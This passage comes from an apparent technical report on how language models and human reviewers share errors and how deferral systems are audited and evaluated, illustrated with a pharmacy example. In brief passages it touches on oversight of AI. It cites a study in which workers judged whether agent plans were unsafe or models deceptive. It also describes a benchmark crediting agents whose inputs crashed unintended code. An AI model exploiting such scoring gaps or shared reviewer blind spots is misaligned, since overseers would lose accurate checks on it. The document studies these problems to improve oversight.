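Reviewers can also pick up errors from models. A pharmacist who consults a language model before answering a question is no longer an independent check, even if the pharmacy has hidden its own model's answer from her. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians, but that biased suggestions markedly reduced the benefit. In the trial of physicians with 20 hours of instruction in AI, incorrect advice lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, according to Amoei and colleagues. Consulting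 a different company's model gives the pharmacist little independence if that model tends to make the same mistakes as the pharmacy's.

### Errors that models share with each other

How likely that is depends on how much different models' errors overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency. It compares the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, *o*, with the share expected from independent models of the same accuracy, *e*:

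error consistency = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

In the 10,000-question example, *e* is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82. With 600 shared errors, *o* is 0.92, so the error consistency is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. This equals the correlation in the table because the model and the pharmacist are equally accurate.

Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Suppose the 10,000 questions had four options each, and the two models chose the same wrong option on only 300 of the 600 questions that both got wrong. Error consistency would still be 0.56, but CAPA would be 0.41 if each model gave its chosen answer a probability of 1. The lower figure is more relevant to labels, because two different wrong answers at least show up as a disagreement.

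They applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped beyond what their accuracy would predict. The overlap was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

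*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and up to ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models, even when they had neither in common. The measure doesn't show how often both models err, and in a yes-or-no task it is always 100% because there is only one wrong answer.

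Both groups also tested replacing the reference label with one model's judgment. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. The formula for apparent accuracy predicts this, because a stronger model is right on more of the questions that the judge gets wrong. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without a key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for those models' true accuracy. In a separate experiment, a strong model learned less from a weaker model's labels when the two made similar mistakes, although differences in accuracy explained part of that pattern.

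The models in these two papers are now old, and multiple-choice exams differ greatly from a pharmacy's chat service. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used 568 yes-or-no questions about real events from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and found that the average correlation between models' errors was 0.77. The correlation was almost the same without the 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

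This number is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it seems, because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing about them independently pick random probabilities with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

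Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had influenced human forecasters. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Spiro compared the site's combined forecast shortly before the launch with the forecast three months later. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20), but they had also moved towards what eventually happened. After Spiro controlled for that, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. With so few questions, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule out an influence. These forecasters were also far more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them.

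The models may instead have learned their errors from people. Before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters overestimated the chance of "yes" in much the same subjects as the models later did. On technology questions, both overestimated it by an average of 25 points. The correlation between human and model overestimates across subjects was 0.87, and Spiro takes this as a sign that the models learned human biases from their training text. However, the correlation is based on only five subjects, one of them with 16 questions, and is not statistically significant by the usual standard. For questions resolved after the launch, the correlation was −0.28, based on even fewer questions.

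### Errors that people and models share

The overlap between two models' errors does not show how often either model will make the same errors as a pharmacist. Two models may have learned the same 600 errors from an outdated manual. The correlation between the models would be the same whether the pharmacists trained on the old edition and might share all of those errors, or trained after its revision and would share none.

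People probably share fewer errors with models than models share with each other. Amoei and colleagues point out that clinicians' errors are associated with fatigue and burnout, and that clinicians give too much weight to diagnoses they have recently seen. Models don't get tired, but their accuracy can change when the same clinical facts appear in a different order. A pharmacist may also have information the model lacks, which keeps her from making the same mistake.

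People and language models can make the same kinds of error on different problems, just as two students can both lose most of their marks through sign errors in different questions. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted reasoning errors into categories and found that models had a similar mix to people's, but a similar mix does not show that they get the same problems wrong. To measure shared errors, a study needs answers from people and models to the same problems, along with independent reference labels, and few studies have both.

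The largest study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. A committee of three workers was right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The committee alone was right on 12.7%, so both were wrong on 22.0%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13.0%. The committee got about 76% of items right when Sonnet was right, but only 37% when Sonnet was wrong.

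On a held-out set of items, the correlation was 0.41 between human and model errors and 0.60 between Sonnet's and Google's Gemini's errors. On these tasks, a pharmacy that used the error overlap between two models to estimate the overlap between a model and a reviewer would have overestimated it.

The gap disappeared in one version of the study, where workers saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Their errors then overlapped with Sonnet's about as much as Gemini's did. The workers' overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but on the items that Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. These figures imply that the workers and Sonnet were both wrong on 27.6% of items and that the correlation between their errors was about 0.62.

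If every item had been a yes-or-no question, the model's apparent error rate would have been 28% when scored against the unaided workers and 18% when scored against the assisted ones. Its true error rate was 35%. These real data show the same effect as the pharmacy example, in which the labels made the model look better although it had not changed. Shi and colleagues caution that comparing the two conditions doesn't prove the assistance caused the change. The workers were also not experts, and the researchers chose tasks on which models were less than 70% accurate, so shared errors are probably much rarer on everyday questions.

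The best evidence on experts comes from *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), in which physicians and five language models, including GPT-4, listed possible diagnoses for 2,133 written cases. An individual physician's list contained the correct diagnosis 51% of the time overall, but only 30% to 38% of the time when a model had missed it, depending on the model. For the model with the fewest misses, the published figures imply that the physician and the model both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their errors were independent. Part of the overlap may come from the scoring software, which matched free-text diagnoses to a standard vocabulary and could have marked both wrong when it failed to recognize a correct diagnosis.

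In a small comparison in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), models and experts shared hardly more errors than would be expected by chance. Two fine-tuned models, working together, and the majority of 48 experts judged the same 89 pitches for management research. The models were wrong on 33 pitches and the experts on 52. Both were wrong on 20, compared with the 19 expected if their errors were independent.

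| Comparison | People wrong | Model wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers and Sonnet (Shi and colleagues) | 37.5% | 34.7% | 22.0% | 13.0% | 0.39 |
| The same, with Sonnet's suggestions | 38.3% | 34.7% | 27.6% | 13.3% | 0.62 |
| Physicians and the best model (Zöller and colleagues) | 49% | 34% | 24% | 17% | 0.31 |
| Experts and fine-tuned models (research pitches) | 58.4% | 37.1% | 22.5% | 21.7% | 0.03 |

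The correlations in the table are calculated from the published rates. The first covers all of Shi and colleagues' items, so it is slightly lower than the 0.41 they report.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured the correlation for numerical forecasts, using GPT-5 models. It was 0.22 for forecasts of effect sizes in 43 social science experiments and 0.96 for a collection of forecasting questions. The second figure needs caution because the human forecasters' average squared error was 0.514, while answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would have scored 0.25. An error that large suggests something unusual about the data or the scoring. As in Spiro's study, both errors are also calculated from the same outcome.

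None of these studies compares pharmacists with a model that answers patients, and the two in the table that involve experts used models that newer ones now outperform. Amoei and colleagues know of no published count of how often, on a health service's own cases, its language model and unaided clinicians were both right, both wrong, or each right when the other was wrong. The range of correlations in the table is too wide to give a useful estimate of these counts. If a model and a pharmacist were each wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 questions, a correlation of 0.03 would mean about 130 shared errors, and one of 0.62 about 660.

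## Finding and correcting shared errors

Because the range is so wide, the pharmacy has to count its own shared errors. These errors don't show up as disagreements, so it needs to check a random sample of cases where the model and the pharmacist agreed against evidence that neither produced, such as a laboratory result.

### Auditing agreements

Let *e* be the share of agreements that are wrong. The chance that *n* random agreements contain no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1% and *n* is 300, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the pharmacy audits 300 random agreements and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of its agreements are wrong. This bound is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

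In the earlier example, 600 of 9,200 agreements were wrong, so an audit of 400 agreements should find about 26 errors. The estimated error rate is then 6.5%, with a standard error of √(0.065 × 0.935/400), or 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 4% to 9%, or about 380 to 820 shared errors.

Deciding whether to answer or abstain can take far fewer cases than estimating the error rate. On a topic where the model and the pharmacist always agree, abstaining with a penalty of 0.30 is better than answering only if more than 30% of the agreements are wrong. Checking nine random agreements and finding no errors is enough to make that unlikely, because if 30% were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.7⁹, or about 4%.

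Having a panel settle only the disagreements can make the estimates worse. In the example with 600 shared errors, the pharmacist's labels put the model's accuracy at 92%. A panel that settled all 800 disagreements correctly would side with the model on 400 of them, raising the estimate to 96%, although the true figure is 90%. The panel could only raise the estimate because the model already had credit for every agreement, including the shared errors. Adding the audit of the agreements corrects the estimate to 0.04 + 0.92 × (1 − 0.065) = 0.90.

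Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this mistake discrepant resolution, or discrepancy analysis. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* includes a worked example of its problems. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against it because it produces biased estimates. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* develops the statistics for a better design, which also applies the deciding test to a random sample of the cases where the first two tests agreed. The method doesn't assume that the tests' errors are independent.

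Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, used a similar design to check a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which AI agents reproduce known software vulnerabilities. A language model judged twice whether each task's materials were consistent, and the two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks. Experts settled the other 107, and a blind review of 90 agreements changed two labels. After weighting for how they drew the sample, Ding and Wu estimated that 0.85% of the agreed labels were wrong. That would be about 12 labels, so roughly ten errors probably remain, although an estimate based on two errors is very uncertain.

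The audit has to compare the agreed labels with the evidence. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for errors in reasoning about audio, two people independently reviewed 200 random examples on which language models had agreed. The reviewers agreed with each other on the location of errors more than 95% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that the models' agreement was reliable. But agreement between the reviewers mainly shows that the examples were clear. The rate at which they confirmed the models' labels would be more useful.

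### Evidence from outside

If the auditors learned from the same outdated manual as the pharmacist and the model, they will mark the shared errors as correct. A third opinion of the same kind has the same weakness. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a new test for respiratory infections and an existing one gave 86 conflicting results. A third test matched the new one in 55 cases and the existing one in 31. The researchers did not reclassify any results, because the third test was also a molecular panel with its own limits and they had used it only on the conflicting results.

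Later outcomes don't depend on anyone's training, but a single outcome is weak evidence. Suppose a herbal remedy raises a patient's chance of a bleed from 1% to 3%. If the model and the pharmacist wrongly tell 400 patients that they can take it, about 12 will have a bleed instead of 4. The pharmacy might notice a problem with the rule, but most of the wrong answers will appear harmless. If the model and the pharmacist wrongly tell patients not to take a remedy, no outcome will reveal the mistake, just as a lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

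Laboratory tests can answer narrower questions more directly, such as whether a tea contains an ingredient that affects clotting. For code and mathematics, the evidence may come from running a program or checking a formal proof. But the check may answer a slightly different question from the user's. For example, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches what the user asked.

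CyberGym has a similar problem. An agent passes a task if its input crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. Ding and Wu examined 1,286 passes by one model and judged that 89 (7%) triggered a defect other than the intended one. In one case, the task concerned one part of a font-processing program, but the agent's input crashed another part, which the repaired version also happened to fix. Most of these judgments came from a language model and signature matching, so they need checking too.

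The pharmacy can also plant questions whose answers it already knows, for instance about interactions that a recent trial has settled. This lets it test a suspected blind spot without waiting for patients to ask. Planted questions don't show how common shared errors are in practice, because the pharmacy chose them, and they don't reveal a blind spot that nobody has thought of.

Planted cases can also measure the auditors. If auditors catch a share *s* of wrong agreements and wrongly overturn a share *f* of correct ones, the share they overturn is *r* = *es* + *f*(1 − *e*). Solving for the true error rate gives:

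*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the auditors overturn 6.5% of agreements, and planted cases suggest that they catch 80% of errors and overturn 2% of correct answers. The estimated error rate is (0.065 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or 5.8%. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the real ones.

Both the number and the variety of cases matter. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review with planted defects, rechecked 40 of its scoring decisions using another language model and found no disagreements. The researchers note that the error rate could still be about 7%, so the check is far too imprecise to support a rate near 0.5%. The second model might also share the scorer's mistakes, and the sample did not test the scorer's rejections. According to the study's full title, its main result on planted defects did not survive a correction for clustering,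 which is needed because similar cases provide less information than their number suggests. Likewise, 40 planted questions about four drug interactions may reveal little more than four questions would.

### Correcting the labels by kind of case

The audit will reveal the true answers to only a few hundred questions, but its results can be used to correct the labels for the rest. The pharmacy should make these corrections separately for each kind of question, because if it applied the overall rate of 6.5% to every agreement, answering questions about herbal remedies would still appear much better than abstaining.

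Suppose again that all 600 shared errors concern herbal remedies, on which the model and the pharmacist always agree. A random audit of 400 agreements would include about 43 on that topic. The table shows the audit's likely results and the cost of each action based on them. The costs for other questions include the 800 disagreements, in half of which the pharmacist is right.

| Kind of question | Agreements audited | Wrong | Answer | Defer | Abstain |
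|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal remedies | 43 | 26 | 0.60 | 0.65 | **0.30** |
| Everything else | 357 | 0 | **0.04** | 0.09 | 0.30 |

With only 43 cases, the interval for the error rate on herbal remedies is wide, from about 46% to 75%. But even the low end is well above 30%, so the policy should abstain.

To train a policy on these results, the pharmacy can replace each unaudited label with probabilities. If both parties said "yes" to a question about a herbal remedy, the corrected label gives "yes" a weight of 0.40 and "no" a weight of 0.60. The pharmacy should apply the same correction to the pharmacist's record, so that she gets credit for only 40% of those answers. Reversing the agreed answers would leave 40% of them wrong, which is still worse than abstaining.

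A random audit may miss a narrower blind spot. If the model and the pharmacist are both wrong on 60 of 100 questions about a single remedy, a sample of 400 will include only about four of the 100. The pharmacy could instead audit 20 agreements from each of 20 topics, then weight the results by topic size to estimate the overall rate. It should choose the topics before it sees the results, because a topic defined around errors already found will look worse than it is. The pharmacy would need a fresh sample to confirm that topic's error rate.

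### When the same people label and decide

Some organizations start with no outside evidence. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, by Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, describes a closed pipeline in which the people who take the deferred cases also label the training data, and their weaknesses can persist through training.

Suppose experts review yes-or-no cases from two groups, A and B. 75% of the experts guess on group A and are always right on group B, while the other 25% guess on group B and are always right on group A. A system that starts by picking one expert at random is right on 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 of group B's cases, but only 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 of group A's.

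Training then rewards experts who match the system's answer. When that answer comes from a single expert, she gains weight even if she guessed. On group A's cases, the system is three times as likely to pick a guesser as someone who knows the answer. Picking someone who knows the answer raises the system's accuracy three times as much as picking a guesser lowers it, so the two effects cancel and the expected gap stays at 0.25. An expert who gains weight gets picked more often, so a single run can drift in either direction even though the average doesn't change.

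Asking more experts would help in this example because the guesses are independent. With 40 experts, 10 would know the answer to a group A case and 30 would guess, so a majority vote would be right about 96% of the time. But if the 30 shared a false belief instead of guessing, they would outvote the other 10 every time.

Keswani and colleagues propose giving suitable experts more weight at the start, which requires some prior knowledge of who is suitable. A company might match job applicants with employees in the same field, or match social media posts with moderators who write in the same dialect. It could also test each expert on a few cases with known answers. If unsuited experts start with a fifth of the weight of suited ones, the starting accuracies in the example become 0.97 and 0.81, which reduces the gap from 0.25 to 0.16. Training can then identify good experts whom the prior knowledge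 missed, as long as most of the starting weight is on people who are right.

They tested this on artificial data with an orange and a blue group. One simulated expert was always right on orange cases but right on only 20% of blue ones, and the other was the reverse. The experts could see the colours, but the classifier and the deferral policy could not. In one run, accuracy was 0.92 when weak prior knowledge gave the better expert a starting weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, compared with 0.60 when the starting weights were equal. A second version, which gradually phased out the prior knowledge, reached only about 0.75, the most a classifier could achieve without experts.

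A second test used about 25,000 Twitter posts and 40 simulated moderators, 30 of whom were better at judging standard English and 10 at judging African-American English. With two suitable moderators identified for each dialect, the system's accuracy was 0.82 or 0.83, compared with 0.79 for moderators picked at random.

The results for each dialect don't fit the stated design, though. Under that design, a random moderator would be right on 73.5% of posts in standard English and 58.5% of the others, but the paper reports that randomly picked committees were right on 66% of posts in standard English and 87% of those in African-American English. It doesn't explain the reversal, so its figures on fairness between the dialect groups are hard to trust. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the method with real experts.

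### Reviewers with different training or information

Consulting a toxicologist as well as a pharmacist will help only if the toxicologist doesn't share the pharmacist's errors. The pharmacy could test her on the 26 answers in its audit that the model and the pharmacist wrongly agreed on, but it should mix in some of the 374 they correctly agreed on. Otherwise, someone who contradicted every answer would get a perfect score.

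Another person may be preferable to another model. Spiro measured a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of language models, and cites earlier research that typically found 0.1 to 0.3 between individual human forecasters. Those forecasters came from a diverse crowd, however, and pharmacists may be more alike because they share a profession and its textbooks. Different information, such as access to the patient's record, may be more valuable than different training.

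### A second model

Consulting a model from another developer costs less than consulting a toxicologist, and the model doesn't need to write its own answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) gave the first model's answer to a second model and measured how unlikely each word or word fragment was according to that model. Their measure, *cross-model perplexity*, is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the second model assigned to these pieces. A one-word answer has a perplexity of about 1.1 if the second model gives it a probability of 0.90, and 50 if the probability is 0.02.

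They tested seven small models from five families. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, cross-model perplexity was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. A second model of the same size but from another family worked as well as a much larger one. In mathematics, having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two answers scored 90%, compared with 62% for perplexity.

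The method fails when the second model has the same knowledge gaps as the first. For one pair of models on trivia questions, the second model's perplexity was right only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 85%. Gorbett and Jana found that perplexity rose sharply only when the second model did not share the first model's error.

Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Goel and colleagues suggest that even using a different type of architecture may not prevent shared errors.

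*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and each Claude model agreed on 48% to 63% of the questions, and between 6 and 10 of those shared answers were wrong. These figures imply that between a fifth and almost half of the agreements were errors. For two of the three Claude models, this overlap was significantly greater than chance would produce. The sample was small, the questions were hard, and a few may have had faulty answer keys. Newer models may also do better, but agreement between two companies' models was clearly not enough here to show that an answer was right.

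The pharmacy should therefore measure the overlap on questions with independently known answers before it chooses a second model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure. Among the cases where at least one model is wrong, it is the share where both give the same wrong answer. Two models that are each wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 yes-or-no questions would score 5% if their errors were independent and 43% if they shared 600 errors. A low score isn't enough, though, because the second model must also avoid the errors that the first model shares with the pharmacist.

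A second model is most useful for deciding which agreements to check first. Suppose it disputes 240 of the 600 wrong agreements and 344 (4%) of the 8,600 correct ones. About 41% of the disputed agreements are then wrong, so checking 400 of them would uncover about 164 errors, compared with about 26 in a random audit of the same size. But the other 360 errors are among the agreements that the second model doesn't dispute. The pharmacy still needs to check a random sample of those to estimate how many errors both models and the reviewer share.

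### Reviewers with tools

A tool can supply a fact that gathering more opinions would not. If a laboratory analysis of the unlabelled herbal tea raised the pharmacist's chance of being right from 0.62 to 0.95, deferring would be better than abstaining as long as the analysis and the review together cost less than 0.25, which is five times the cost of an ordinary review.

This assumes that the tool draws on different evidence and that the reviewer uses it correctly. An interaction checker built from the same outdated manual would make the pharmacist more confident in the same error. A search engine may return pages that repeat it, and a language model used as a tool is a second model that may make the same error. Even an accurate analysis of the tea can't help if it doesn't test for the ingredient that interacts with warfarin. The pharmacy should test the tool and the reviewer together on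 planted cases, including some where the tool's usual source is known to be wrong.

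## Testing the policy and running it with real reviewers

Once the pharmacy has corrected its labels, it can test the policy on questions not used in training. Each test question needs an answer from the model, a blind answer from a pharmacist, and a reference label that came from neither. Each patient's questions should all go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the policy may score well just by recognizing the patient.

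### What to measure

Suppose the test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The model gets 100 wrong and the pharmacist gets 50 wrong, with 30 questions in both counts. The table compares a learned policy with four baselines. The last three rows have 80% coverage, and for simplicity, no policy abstains. Each error adds 1 to a policy's loss, and each review adds 0.05.

| Policy | Errors among answered questions | Errors among deferred questions | Reviews that corrected nothing | Cost | Cost by the pharmacist's labels |
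|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 of 1,000 | – | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Pharmacist alone | – | 50 of 1,000 | 930 | 100 | 50 |
| Random deferral | 80 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 186 | 100 | 82 |
| Confidence threshold | 40 of 800 | 30 of 200 | 165 | 80 | 60 |
| Learned policy | 45 of 800 | 12 of 200 | 154 | 67 | 51 |

The first three policies have the same cost because the pharmacist's advantage of 5 percentage points exactly offsets the cost of her reviews. The learned policy has the lowest cost, but the confidence threshold leaves fewer errors among the answered questions because it defers whatever the model is unsure of, including 25 of the 30 questions that the pharmacist also gets wrong. Comparing the policies only on answered questions would therefore favor the threshold, even though its cost is higher.

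The learned policy makes 13 fewer errors than the threshold, which could still be luck. Suppose the learned policy is right and the threshold wrong on 37 questions, and the reverse is true on 24. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in eight.

The last column shows what happens if the pharmacist who takes the deferred questions also labels the test set. As in training, all her answers then count as correct, so every policy looks better than it is, and having her answer every question appears best.

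The pharmacy should repeat the comparison at several levels of coverage and for each kind of question. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) compared results at several levels of coverage for the task of telling whether wildlife-camera photographs contained an animal. The model was right on 97.2% of the photographs and an individual volunteer on 96.1%. Choosing the better of the two for every photograph, with hindsight, would have reached 99.4%. No deferral policy could therefore have added more than 2.2 points to the model's accuracy, a limit worth knowing before building one.

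Some researchers use the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which averages the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps across all levels of deferral. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, used it for language models that look for spinal disorders in MRI reports. One small model scored 0.897 when it ranked cases by the probability it stated, and 0.995 when a separate classifier read the model's internal activations. But about 95% of the labels were negative, so a program that always answered "no" and deferred at random would have scored about 0.95. The measure also leaves out the reviewer's errors.

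### When only one party's answer exists

In live use, pharmacists answer only the deferred questions, so the pharmacy can no longer fill in the whole table. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat deferral like a medical treatment and ask what effect it had on the cases that received it. If the pharmacy saves the model's answer to every question, including the deferred ones, and later obtains reference labels, the effect on deferred questions is simply:

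effect = pharmacist's accuracy on deferred questions − model's accuracy on the same questions

The learned policy deferred 200 of the 1,000 questions to the pharmacist. The model would have been wrong on 55 of them and the pharmacist was wrong on 12, so deferring reduced the error rate on those questions by 43/200, or 21.5 points. The usual measure, the rise in overall accuracy, is only 4.3 points because it divides the same 43 errors by all 1,000 questions. The effect per deferred question is easier to compare with the gain needed to justify a review, which is 5 points here.

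Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on one artificial and four real datasets, and reported the most accurate method for each. On a set of small photographs, having people label all of them raised accuracy by 1.9 points. Deferring only a tenth of the photographs raised accuracy on that tenth by 26.5 points, or 2.65 points overall. On galaxy images, deferring more than 30% of cases made the results worse, and the gains from deferring less were not statistically significant.

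The same calculation works for groups of patients. On chest X-rays, deferral raised accuracy on the deferred images of male patients by as much as 26 points. For female patients, the effect was smaller and could have been zero. One significant result and one insignificant one do not prove that the two groups differ, so Palomba and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that deferral helped men but not women. Their results are still a good reason to collect more data on women.

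Before deferring more questions, the pharmacy needs to know how much review helps near the deferral threshold, because questions there may gain nothing even when the average effect is large. It can estimate this by comparing questions just above the threshold with those just below, a method called *regression discontinuity*. Suppose the policy gives each question a score and defers at 0.60 or more. Pharmacists are right on 90% of questions that score slightly above 0.60, and the model is right on 82% of those slightly below. The questions are nearly alike, so the 8-point difference estimates what a pharmacist adds at the threshold. That is more than the 5 points needed to justify a review, so the pharmacy should lower the threshold until the difference shrinks to 5.

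This comparison doesn't need the model's answers to deferred questions, which helps an outside auditor if the company refuses to release them. But it takes many labels. With 200 questions on each side, the estimated jump has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Distinguishing a jump of 8 points from one of 5 would take more than 1,000 questions on each side. In the real datasets, most of the estimates Palomba and colleagues obtained this way were not statistically significant.

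The method also assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. If the pharmacy gave every question about a child a score of exactly 0.60 to make sure a person saw it, the questions on the two sides would no longer be alike. Checking the data can reveal such a problem but can't rule it out. The result applies only to questions near the threshold.

Deferring a small share of questions at random avoids both limits. The pharmacy could send a pharmacist 1% of the questions that the model would otherwise answer, whatever their scores, and count each one 100 times. It would then have both the model's and the pharmacist's answers for a fair sample of those questions, which it could also use for its audits of agreements. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* builds random choice into the policy because the system it describes gets feedback only on whether the action it took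 was right. Palomba and colleagues consider random abstention impractical for deferral systems, but the objection seems weak when the random choice only adds a review. The pharmacy doesn't need to let the model answer questions that the policy would defer, because it can save the model's answers to those questions without sending them.

### How the mix of deferred cases affects reviewers

Tests on stored answers assume that a pharmacist would answer a deferred question the same way she did in the original collection. This may not hold, because deferral changes the mix of cases a reviewer sees (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, *Too Much of the Same*, 2026).

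They first trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, 3.21% of which showed a pneumothorax (air around the lung). At 90% coverage, with the other 10% of cases deferred, the methods deferred 38.1%, 46% and 48.3% of the positive cases. Deferring so many may be right if the model is bad at positive cases. If positives are as rare among new X-rays as in training, they would make up about 12% to 16% of the deferred cases. A radiologist would then see them four or five times as often as usual, but most of her cases would still be negative.

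The deferred cases can also become unbalanced the other way. When Pesenti and colleagues made one of two kinds of galaxy rare in the training data, that kind's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% with two of the three methods, and to 67% with the third.

They then asked 226 people to each classify 150 deferred galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of both kinds, a second saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 10%. Nobody was told whether their answers were right. The figures for non-smooth galaxies in the table are calculated from the other two columns.

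| Images shown | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth | 0.75 | 0.72 | about 0.78 |
| 90% smooth | 0.65 | 0.62 | – |
| 10% smooth | 0.66 | 0.79 | about 0.65 |

People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was common. The statistical test found no effect of the mix when it gave both kinds equal weight, but it found a very clear difference between the kinds. Overall accuracy was 9 to 10 points lower in the groups with a lopsided mix. This matters more for a deferral system, because reviewers spend most of their time on the common kind.

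This is the opposite of what happens in baggage screening, where people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that their participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers, as students do after five "C" answers in a row on a multiple-choice exam. In the lopsided groups, people who switched answers after a longer run were more likely to be wrong. However, that analysis was exploratory, and the participants were not experts, whereas a pharmacist who has taken deferred questions for months probably knows that the answer is usually "no".

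The researchers suggest warning reviewers that the mix of questions may be uneven, but they haven't tested whether this helps. Meanwhile, the pharmacy should estimate *b* from deferred questions in live use, since a pharmacist's accuracy on those may differ from their accuracy on an ordinary mix.

### What to tell the reviewer

What people are told about a deferred case also matters. Bondi and colleagues showed people 80 wildlife photographs that the model had deferred, and varied whether the screen mentioned the deferral and whether it gave the model's prediction. People's accuracy was 58.4% when they saw neither and 61.9% when they were told only about the deferral. Across all conditions, accuracy was 57.8% with the prediction and 60.2% without it.

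So it seems better to tell reviewers that the model deferred without showing them its prediction. But Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them, which is no better than chance. Showing reviewers a prediction might help if the model were right 80% of the time.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, compared deferral with having no AI. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI system scored each of three causes. For one group, the system withheld all of its wrong scores and a few right ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". On the causes where the system's score was wrong or withheld, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the wrong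 scores, and somewhere in between with deferral.

However, clinicians who saw the message left significantly more conditions untreated than they did without AI. They may have taken the missing score as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though each had confirmed beforehand that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. A pharmacist who is used to seeing the model's warnings might also take the lack of one as reassurance. The pharmacy should therefore count wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers separately, because a policy can improve overall accuracy while increasing the more dangerous kind of error.

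*Guided deferral* gives the reviewer more help. In the system that Strong and colleagues built, a language model sends the reviewer any MRI report it is uncertain about, along with its estimate of the probability of a disorder and the best reasons for and against thinking one is present. They tested this with 20 biomedical researchers who were not spine specialists, using the 30 most uncertain of 540 test cases. Each person answered first. If their answer differed from the model's, they saw the guidance and could change their answer.

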